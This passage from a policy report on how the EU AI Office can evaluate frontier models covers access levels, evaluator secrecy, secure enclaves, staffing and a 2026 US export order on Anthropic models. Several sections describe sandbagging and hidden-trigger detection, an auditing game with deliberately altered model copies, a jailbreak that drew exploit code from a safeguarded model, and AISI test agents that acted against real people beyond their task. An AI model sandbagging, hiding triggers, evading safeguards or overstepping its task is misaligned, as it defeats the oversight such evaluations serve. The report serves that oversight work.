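Charnock and colleagues try to make the Code of Practice's loose standard of "appropriate" access more precise. They treat access as a combination of what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells her and how long she has. They sort the information into four groups: the training data, how the company will deploy the model, its internal tests and its safeguards. From these they build three Access Levels, each including everything in the one before.

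| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Black-box access to versions from different stages of training and a helpful-only version, with written reasoning and filters that can be switched off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks words | Full view of the internals, with the ability to change them and to set new training goals |
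| **Training data** | Topics and sources that the company included or left out | No addition | Detailed breakdown of the data and how the company selected it |
| **Deployment** | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Non-public settings and connections to other software | Design of the scaffold |
| **Internal tests** | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
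| **Safeguards** | List of safeguards, their design and how well they perform | No addition | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Suggested use** | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

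The Code recognises three standards that "appropriate" access might meet, and Charnock and colleagues match an access level to each. AL1 corresponds to "best practice", the methods that providers generally accept as the best available. AL2 corresponds to "the state of the art", which is at the forefront of research and goes beyond best practice. AL3 corresponds to "more innovative" methods. A provider that meets either of the first two standards doesn't automatically comply with the Code.

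AL1 includes more access than "black-box" suggests. Charnock and colleagues derive much of it from a measure on monitoring after release, which requires providers to let external evaluators use the model versions with the fewest safeguards and read their reasoning. They argue that evaluators should have the same access before release, since it would cost about as much and be no less secure. A provider could answer that the Code's drafters would have stated this requirement if they had intended it, and Charnock and colleagues concede that other interpretations are possible.

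Their argument about time is less convincing. They say AL1 leaves evaluators too little time to repeat tests or design new ones, yet it has the same 20-day minimum as AL2. During a longer evaluation, a company may also keep changing the model over those four weeks and release a version the evaluators never tested.

One kind of access can make up for a lack of another only to a limited extent. A hidden trigger may be almost impossible to find through prompts even if the evaluator has all the training data, and full internal reports are of little use without time to read them. But a company that can offer only a short period of access can also provide output probabilities, which let the evaluator reach a reliable figure with fewer attempts.

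Current practice is uneven. Companies have at various times offered fine-tuning, output probabilities and some control over how the model picks words. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with design details and known weaknesses. But Charnock and colleagues found no company that had disclosed more about training data than AL1 requires or given evaluators more than 20 business days. External evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, well short of AL1. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so companies may have given more in private.

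When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it cautioned that it had tested the model for a relatively short time with only simple scaffolds, and that more effort would probably bring out higher performance. In a later evaluation of an OpenAI model, METR could also read the model's reasoning, which Charnock and colleagues count among recent improvements. This progress may since have reversed. Some testers complained in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

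### The case against deeper access

Providers have good reasons to hesitate before agreeing to AL3. Someone could steal or reconstruct the weights, and evaluators create dangerous material as they work. An evaluator might find fine-tuning data that brings out the model's full hacking ability, or a set of requests that gets past its filters. Notes recording either would be almost as useful to a criminal as the weights.

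Trade secrets can be very valuable. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned a year's worth of improvements could match a model's performance using roughly a third of the computing power. Deeper access also makes more work for the company's staff, who have to build a secure interface and supervise the evaluators.

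Evaluators can cause accidents. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, beyond anything in their task. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests, restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI has three years of experience, and a newer team with a more capable model and no safeguards could cause more harm. A provider can reasonably ask how secure evaluators are before it gives them more access.

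Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks. Besides keeping the weights on its own servers, a company can have the evaluator work in a monitored room, with a temporary account that gives her only what her task requires. A contract can forbid her from sharing what she learns, and the company can appoint one person to handle her requests. Financial and medicines regulators already use many of these arrangements, but they were still untried for white-box access to closed commercial models as of January 2026.

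Most of these measures protect only the company. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need secrecy as well, and that earlier proposals largely ignored this. If a company can read the test questions, the questions may end up in its next model's training data, and a high score will no longer mean much. A company could also prepare for the test on purpose. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that detected an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. An AI company usually knows when an evaluator is using its model and controls the servers that run it, so it would not need to detect the test.

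Some evaluators already hold back their best tests for this reason. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept the fully private set away from the company's API. The EU's implementing regulation lets the Commission order a provider to switch off logging, but evaluators would still have to trust that the provider had done so.

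The opposing argument is that evaluations get worse when evaluators keep their methods secret from developers. After the organisation now known as METR audited one of its models, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. They would still rather give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows.

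### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave might protect both sides. It is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe how a company and an evaluator could use one:

1. They start an enclave, often on a rented cloud server, with software that both have agreed on.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of that software. If anyone has changed a single line, the fingerprint will be different.
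3. Both sides check the fingerprint. The company then sends in the weights, and the evaluator sends in her questions.
4. Each side may keep parts of its code secret, but those parts can use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

Anthropic and AISI tried an early version in 2024. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the trial, in which the test took less than two hours to run. The model (GPT-2, from 2019) and the biology questions were already public, so neither needed protecting. Anthropic could also read AISI's evaluation code. The trial showed that a government body and a company could agree on the procedure and carry it out.

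In the trial that Trask and colleagues reported in November 2026, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model with private weights. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, provided questions it had never shown to any model, on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Staff of the auditing institute AVERI encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed.

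The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Google did not have time to rewrite all its software to use only open code, so AVERI accepted some parts that it couldn't inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the fingerprint. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model. Many of the paper's co-authors work for Google.

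The model ran on a single chip, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to the many chips that the largest models need. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The enclave kept the questions secret, but the evaluators only sent prompts and read answers. The same technology might one day let evaluators examine a model's internals without being able to copy the weights, but neither trial attempted this.

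Cryptographers have proposed zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a test correctly without revealing the model. These are still too inefficient for very large computations, and the versions that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed assume that the company can see the whole audit. A neutral intermediary that sees everything would be technically simpler, but the companies would have to give up some control to it, and both sides would have to trust it.

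### Dependence on companies' goodwill

Better technology cannot help an evaluator if the company declines to work with them. Bucknall and colleagues observe that when agreements are voluntary, a company can refuse an evaluator whose terms it dislikes. Evaluators therefore tend to accept little access and weak guarantees of their own privacy. AISI still depends on voluntary agreements. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute wants to help set standards with the industry and is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

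Evaluators also depend on individual employees, who know which results looked strange and which tests the company never ran. A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely such people can speak. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

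The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

A company must be able to enforce rules on confidential information to let outsiders in safely. But whichever account is right, staff who are unsure what they may share will probably tell evaluators less. A clear written agreement on this would protect both the staff and the company.

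The AI Office has legal powers, so a provider cannot simply walk away from it. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and seriously weaken the models' security. The Office could also order a provider to hand over the weights and still not get help from the engineers who understand them.

### Which risks need white-box access

How much access an evaluator needs depends on what they want to find out, and much of what the AI Office will want to know doesn't require access to a model's weights.

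| Question | Access likely to be enough | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can users get dangerous help from the public version? | Black-box, with details of the safeguards | One successful attempt is proof, and details of the safeguards show where to try. |
| What could the model do at most, for example if criminals stole it? | A helpful-only version and fine-tuning (AL2) | Fine-tuning nearly always did at least as well as the best prompt in the study by Che and colleagues. |
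| Does it behave as well in real use as in tests? | Records of real use, as well as the model | Tests alone can make it look better or worse than it is. |
| Is it sandbagging? | Fine-tuning first, then white-box if doubts remain | A model might resist fine-tuning, and its internals may hold signs that its answers do not. |
| Does a hidden trigger change its behaviour? | White-box | An evaluator is unlikely to guess the trigger. |
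| Could someone steal the weights? | Documents and a visit to the company | The answer depends on the company's security. |

For the hospital-hacking model, the AI Office could reasonably start with AL2. If the model breaks into the practice network after fine-tuning, the Office knows it has the ability and can turn to the safeguards. The Office would need white-box access mainly if the model kept failing and there were signs the failure was not genuine, such as much better results in the company's own tests.

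The evidence is weakest on sandbagging and hidden triggers, and an experiment could improve it. AISI has already used a suitable format, the "auditing game", in which one team prepares the models and another tries to work out which of them are hiding something. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game that evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

A company could do the same with a closed frontier model. It would train some copies to underperform or to respond to a secret trigger, and leave others unchanged. Equally skilled teams would then examine the copies for the same 20 business days, with AL1, AL2 or AL3 access assigned at random. The unchanged copies are essential for measuring false alarms, since a team that flagged every model would catch every altered copy. To distinguish a detection rate of 50% from one of 90% by the usual statistical standards, the teams at each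 access level would need to examine about 20 altered copies. That is a lot of work, but fine-tuning a copy costs far less than training a new model.

If the AL3 teams did little better than the AL2 teams, the AI Office could forgo access to the weights in most cases. If the AL3 teams caught many more of the altered copies, the Office would have good grounds to demand white-box access to the most capable models despite the risks. However, the experiment would cover only the kinds of concealment the company had planted, and a model that learned to hide an ability during ordinary training might hide it differently.

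## How much staff, skill and computing evaluation takes

To run even the AL2 test on the hospital-hacking model, the AI Office needs a realistic copy of a hospital network, people who know how attackers work, and secure storage for the results. It also needs other specialists to examine the same model for biological weapons and loss-of-control risks.

### What one evaluation consumes

Specialist judgement is the hardest part of evaluation to replace. Someone who has broken into real networks has to judge whether the model's attack would work outside the test, and a biologist has to tell useful advice about growing a pathogen from advice that only sounds useful. Few people can make both judgements. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists ten kinds of technology specialist that the Office wants, including experts in model security, interpretability and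 computing hardware.

Evaluation takes engineers to build the practice networks and scaffolds, and people to write the test questions. In an early tender, the British technology ministry, DSIT, valued a project to develop the UK AI Security Institute's chemistry and biology tests at £950,000. That sum covered a single risk area. Evaluators also have to replace questions that leak into training data or that every new model answers correctly.

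To interpret a model's score, evaluators also need to know how people do on the same tasks. For HCAST, a 2025 set of 189 tasks in software, hacking and reasoning, METR collected 563 attempts by skilled people, which took more than 1,500 hours in total. An uplift study, which compares people working with and without a model's help, needs even more participants. If 20% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure alone and 40% can do it with the model, researchers need about 80 people in each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. No regulator could recruit, train and observe 160 novices during four weeks of access to a new model, so it would have to run such studies on a few models and draw inferences about the others.

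Computing needs depend on where the model runs. A closed model normally stays on the provider's servers, and the evaluator mainly needs machines for the practice networks and for grading answers. Evaluators can test a model with downloadable weights without anyone granting access, but they have to supply the hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Stored at one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which is the entire memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model takes additional memory.

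Repeating tests adds to the cost. The 300,000 attempts on the hospital's server needed to rule out a very rare success would cost €300,000 even if each attempt used only €1 of computing, which is cheap for an agent that works for an hour.

Evaluators need secure facilities as much as hardware, because they produce material that criminals would want and run agents that can escape. A regulator with one test facility could lose a couple of months of work to an accident like the UK institute's in August 2026.

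All this has to fit into 20 business days of access, or sometimes less than a week. A team can only use this time well if it has built its environments, tested its questions and measured human performance before access begins. Most of the work therefore happens between periods of access, so a regulator needs to have the staff for it before an alarming model appears.

### The AI Office's staff and budget

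In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Agence Europe reported that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The other hundred or so can't be counted as available evaluators, because the European Commission also has the AI Office promote AI development in Europe and coordinate international policy, and its staff include lawyers and administrative assistants.

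Other counts of the safety unit are slightly lower. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put it at 36 people in late July, and a New York Times article that Uuk summarised in October put it at about 40. Vacancies or different counting methods may explain the difference. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 people for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together, which leaves 30 to 35 in the compliance unit.

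*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. These are probably the same posts as the roughly 40 contract jobs that the Commission was then advertising. The jobs are additional, but the Commission expects to fill them over the course of 2027. They depend on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment.

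Not all 40 recruits will test models. The call is for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, and the Commission hasn't said how it will divide the posts among them or between the two units. The mix makes sense, because a case that ends in a fine needs lawyers and people who keep the files in order, but perhaps only half the recruits will be able to help with an evaluation.

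Recruitment has fallen behind earlier plans. In May 2025 the AI Office intended to grow from 100 to 140 posts by the end of that year (Euronews, 2025). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that by the autumn it had more than 125 staff and hoped to add another 35 before the new year. That would have brought the total to about 160, some 20 more than the figure Virkkunen gave the following June. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan for 53 more people, but these posts were for the Office's new duties over AI systems and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out products under supervision.

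When the Commission set up the AI Office, the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027 included no extra funding for it, according to Euronews (2024). The Commission planned to transfer 20 of its own staff and recruit 80 people from elsewhere. Transformer, citing the Center for Future Generations, puts the AI Office's initial funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million the British institute started with.

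The European Commission said before August 2026 that the AI Office had "established the structures and competencies needed" to use its powers. Five members of the European Parliament from across the political groups had told it in May that the Office's resourcing "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". One of them, the German conservative Axel Voss, complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Both claims can be true, because a unit of 40 people could have all the skills it needs but too little time to apply them to more than a few models.

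### Contractors and advisers

To make up for its small staff, the AI Office put €9.08 million of technical work out to tender, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six lots each cover one risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and wider social harm. Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors for these lots must describe how a model could cause harm and set thresholds for concern. They must also write new tests that only the Commission can see, brief it on new models and incidents, and carry out complex evaluations on request. The sixth lot pays for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

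The private tests may be the most valuable purchase, but the sums are modest. If the lots were equal and each lasted three years, each risk area would get about €500,000 a year. The €300,000 hacking test would cost more than half of one year's money.

A single lot can involve six organisations, as FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) shows. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads a group with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. Three subcontractors add expertise on threats and on building tests. The three-year contract includes assessments of frontier models. FAR.AI also has a part in the lot on manipulation, and the consultancy Technopolis Group describes its share of the work on social harm in *AI safety project work* (2026).

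The AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, who supports its work on testing and evaluation, as well as innovation and the adoption of AI. Applications for the post closed in December 2024, and the European Commission named Abate in an announcement in August 2026, the month enforcement began. The Office had nobody in this role for much of the time it was preparing its evaluations.

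The 60 members of the Scientific Panel bring a wider range of knowledge. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists evaluation methods and deciding which models to classify as posing systemic risk as part of their remit. But they have other jobs. If each gave the AI Office one day a month, the panel would contribute 720 days a year, about as much as three full-time employees. Members could quickly spot flaws in a test plan, but someone else would have to do the weeks of work needed to fix them.

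### British and American capacity

The British institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. That was more than twice the size of the AI Office's whole safety unit a year later, even though the institute has no law to enforce. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The government promised it priority use of Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol.

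It also planned to buy in more help than the AI Office did. In a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement service, DSIT estimated that a proposed framework for outside evaluations, research and human studies would be worth £19.5 million over three years. That is more than twice the value of the EU's tender, although the framework wouldn't commit the government to spending the full amount.

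The US centre, which ABC News calls "tiny", shows that a small body can test many models. But its count of more than 40 evaluations is a poor measure of depth, since a two-day check and a two-month investigation each count as one. Its work also depends heavily on the government of the day. The centre's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

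Evaluators with the staff, skill and computing to test frontier models, but no legal powers, have produced much of the public knowledge about them, including the British institute's findings on monitoring. But the institute could do nothing when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it access.

The AI Office has so far obtained documents through its legal powers, but it has not announced any access decision. Four months is a short time, and doubts about whether the law covers unreleased models may explain the delay just as well as a shortage of staff.

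Before August 2026, the AI Office lacked strong powers and had little capacity. The Next Web reports that the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic did offer access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

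The Commission has relied on documents to enforce a law before. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Within months of that law's first duties for large platforms taking effect, the Commission opened proceedings against X, and it later opened others against TikTok and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take the law more seriously. However, the team enforcing the Digital Services Act was larger and had experience of competition cases. It could also see much of what the platforms did by using them, whereas an AI model's dangerous ability may stay hidden until someone with the right skills looks for it.

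### Why evaluators are hard to recruit

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring technical staff. Transformer found salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000 in the AI Office's job advertisements, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn over a million dollars a year. The Commission's fixed pay scales leave little room to offer more, while the British institute can pay above normal civil service rates.

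Recruitment rules shrink the pool further. Candidates for the 2027 posts must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a general selection test. The first contract lasts one year, with extensions up to six, so leaving a permanent job in London or San Francisco would be a considerable risk. Hiring takes several months, and Uuk says some candidates have taken other jobs while they waited. Political pressure for a balance of nationalities also slows hiring, although no formal rule seems to require one.

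The Commission can make exceptions to the citizenship rule when it needs people from outside the EU, but it knows that doing so can provoke political opposition. In 2023 it chose the American economist Fiona Scott Morton as chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from President Emmanuel Macron of France. The British institute advertises that it can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles.

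The AI Office has still attracted good people. Transformer names Jan Brauner, an AI researcher from Oxford and RAND; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. But at least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025, and recruitment between public evaluators doesn't increase the total supply of evaluators.

Outside experts are also scarce. SecureBio (2026) announced that its work for the AI Office was its second large government contract for biological tests, after one from the US centre. Sharing a contractor saves effort, because the second customer benefits from what the contractor learned for the first. But a mistake in SecureBio's methods could mislead both governments, and the company may be busy when either urgently needs a test. Rules on independence may exclude some of the alternatives.

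Companies keep releasing new models. In July 2026 developers were comparing Kimi K3 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. By December the British institute was publishing results for GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2. An evaluation that took five months to arrange, conduct and write up would have described a model most customers had stopped using.

### A year's workload

This rough calculation of how many models the AI Office could test assumes that a thorough evaluation takes eight weeks: two to prepare, four with access to the model and two to analyse the results. The tests and practice networks already exist, so the team only has to adapt them. The staffing below is also an assumption, chosen to match the tasks described earlier.

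| Work | People | Weeks each | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging hacking, biology and loss of control | 6 (2 for each risk) | 8 | 48 |
| Adapting test environments and scaffolds | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| Fine-tuning the model | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Comparing results with human performance | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Legal work and project management | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 14 | | 100 |

Now suppose that six providers each make three major releases a year. Testing all 18 would take 1,800 person-weeks.

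The safety unit has about 40 people. If each works 44 weeks a year and spends 40% of that time on evaluations, the unit has 704 person-weeks for them, enough for seven evaluations. The rest of the time would go to reading providers' reports, holding compliance dialogues, following up incidents and developing new tests. Spread over the year, 704 person-weeks is 13 or 14 people working on evaluations at any time. A single evaluation occupies 12 or 13 people on average, so if OpenAI and Google released models in the same month, one of the models would have to wait to be evaluated.

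The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the team could do a sound evaluation in 50 person-weeks, it could test 14 models a year. If incidents left only a fifth of its time for evaluations, it could test three or four.

The Act doesn't require the AI Office to examine every release equally closely. The Office could give six models a full evaluation and the other 12 a lighter check of 25 person-weeks each. The total would fall to 900 person-weeks, which a safety unit of 51 people could manage. This is a sensible way to use a small staff if the Office can tell in advance which models need a full evaluation, but it would have to rely largely on the providers' own reports to decide.

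According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain, one of the non-profits behind the open letter to EU leaders, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph does not give the calculation behind this number, but it can be checked against the assumptions above. Evaluating all 18 releases in full would take a safety unit of about 102 people, which comes to just over 130 with the 30 or so in the compliance unit. A staff of 160 would leave room for about 23 full evaluations a year, so the recommendation looks reasonable if the pace of releases rises slightly, and generous if the Office tests selectively.

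The two units have 71 people now and would have about 111 if the Commission filled all the 2027 posts. They would then need another 49 by 2030 to reach Pour Demain's figure. In December 2024, Voss asked for at least 200 in these two units.

### Ways to close the gap

Contractors are the quickest source of help, and the AI Office already has some. How much they can add depends on how much of the €9.08 million goes to testing. If a quarter of it were spent on testing over three years, at €5,000 per person-week, the AI Office would gain about 150 person-weeks a year, enough for one and a half full evaluations. A larger contract would buy more, but the Office would still need its own experts to choose the tests, check the results and defend them against a provider's lawyers.

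Secondments would get round the pay scale, because the home employer usually keeps paying the salary. A specialist from a national cybersecurity agency could spend six months on the AI Office's hacking tests and take the experience home. But the member states have few such people to lend. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, as published by the Council of the European Union, cites national authorities' difficulty in finding specialists as a reason to give the AI Office more of the supervision of AI systems. That extra work will also draw on the staff the Office needs for evaluation. People seconded from AI companies would have the most relevant skills but also an obvious conflict of interest.

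Public institutes could also share the testing. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is developing common methods and standards for documentation. Common methods would save the AI Office from building every test itself. Sharing results would save more work, since the British institute could test a model's ability to hack while the AI Office tested it for biological risks. But companies might give the British institute less access if its findings could lead to an EU fine. The AI Office would also have trouble relying in court on a test it had not run and could not fully disclose.

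Automation could save the most time. Software can set up a practice network, run thousands of attempts on it and sort the results, and AI agents can write much of that software. The sixth lot of the tender should help. If automation halved the work of the engineers and the fine-tuning specialists, a full evaluation would take 84 person-weeks instead of 100. If AI tools also halved the work of the six risk specialists, that would save another 24 person-weeks, bringing the total to 60.

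The specialists' work is the riskiest part to automate. Software may fail to detect a faulty test, such as the one the British institute accidentally made impossible, and a grading model may miss the same things as the model it grades, especially if the same company made both. The AI Office could use software for the routine results and have specialists read the surprising ones, and also a random sample of the rest to check what the software missed.

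The remedies might close the gap together, though none would alone. If half of the 2027 recruits join the safety unit as evaluators, contractors add 150 person-weeks a year, and automation cuts a full evaluation to 60 person-weeks, the AI Office could test about 20 models a year, slightly more than the 18 assumed. It probably couldn't reach that rate before 2028, because the recruits will arrive during 2027 and need training. The estimate also assumes that the 2027 budget survives negotiation and that automation doesn't make the tests worse.

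### How to tell whether capacity is adequate

Staff numbers alone are poor evidence of the AI Office's capacity to evaluate models. A better measure is how long it takes to get from an access decision to a finding, compared with how long the model stays in use. The Commission could publish this figure, along with the number of evaluations completed and the level of access used in each, without revealing trade secrets. It could also state how many specialists it has for each risk, because a unit of 60 with only one biologist would have a serious weakness that the total would not show.

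The quality of evaluations needs a separate test. The AI Office's own team could play an auditing game against a company or another institute. The AI Office and the British institute could also evaluate the same model independently and then compare findings. If one found a dangerous ability that the other missed, both would learn where they were weak. A team with enough capacity should be able to do this while evaluating a second model, since companies will not schedule their releases around its workload.

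The AI Office could begin by evaluating a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. It would need only hardware and staff, not an access decision, Moonshot's cooperation or a ruling on unreleased models. If it published a competent evaluation within two months of such a model's release, providers would have good reason to believe it could examine theirs.

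## How US restrictions cut off foreign access in 2026

The AI Office needs the provider's cooperation to evaluate the strongest American models, though not to evaluate Kimi K3. In June 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to two of its models without a licence. The AI Office's powers did not begin until August, so the public evaluators affected were those working by agreement with the companies.

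### The EU's negotiations for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and limited it to selected partners in Project Glasswing, though the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about what such a model could do to the financial system.

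EU bodies had to negotiate for access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered ENISA access in early June, after weeks of talks. ENISA has no power to fine the company.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos on 2 June, the same day a White House order invited developers to let the US government test models before anyone else. Lobbying had reportedly cut the order's testing period from 90 days to 30. RUSI objects to the secrecy, not to governments testing models early. The threshold that determines which models the US government sees first is classified, whereas the AI Office's powers are set out in a published law.

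On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private organisations helped Anthropic's staff try to defeat Fable 5's safeguards.

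### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to two of its models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

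Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The law firm warned customers that the ban could also cover people who never logged in to Claude, because a company's internal software might automatically send their requests to one of the two models.

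The government did not publish its reasons, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. Other sources gave three explanations, of which the best documented is a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos 5. Reuters, in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), cited concern about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries.

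Anthropic disputed the importance of the jailbreak. It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no frontier developer could release one, because nobody yet knows how to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

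Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument and ran the comparison itself. But it named the models it tested, so others could check the result. It also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

The jailbreak also explains only part of the order. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards to bypass, and Anthropic had chosen who received it. A ban on foreigners would not have stopped an American criminal from using the same jailbreak on Fable 5. The suspicion about China fits the order better, but the only evidence for it is a single anonymous source.

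Allies asked for exemptions. At the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains, Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, sought one for British citizens and companies. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). Accounts of the summit differ. Chatham House mentions attempts to negotiate a scheme for "trusted partners", while RUSI says European leaders did not discuss the directive when they met President Trump and the heads of the AI companies.

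### How using a model can count as an export

US export controls apply to goods that leave the country and also to technology, meaning the information needed to make or use a product. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer in San Francisco may therefore need the same licence to show a controlled chip design to a French colleague in the office as to email it to Paris.

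The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular export without publishing a new rule, by sending the company an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The breadth of the order was unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national rather than a few named buyers. It was also a sharp change of policy. In May 2025 the same administration had announced that it would rescind President Biden's AI export rule because the rule would have "stifled American innovation".

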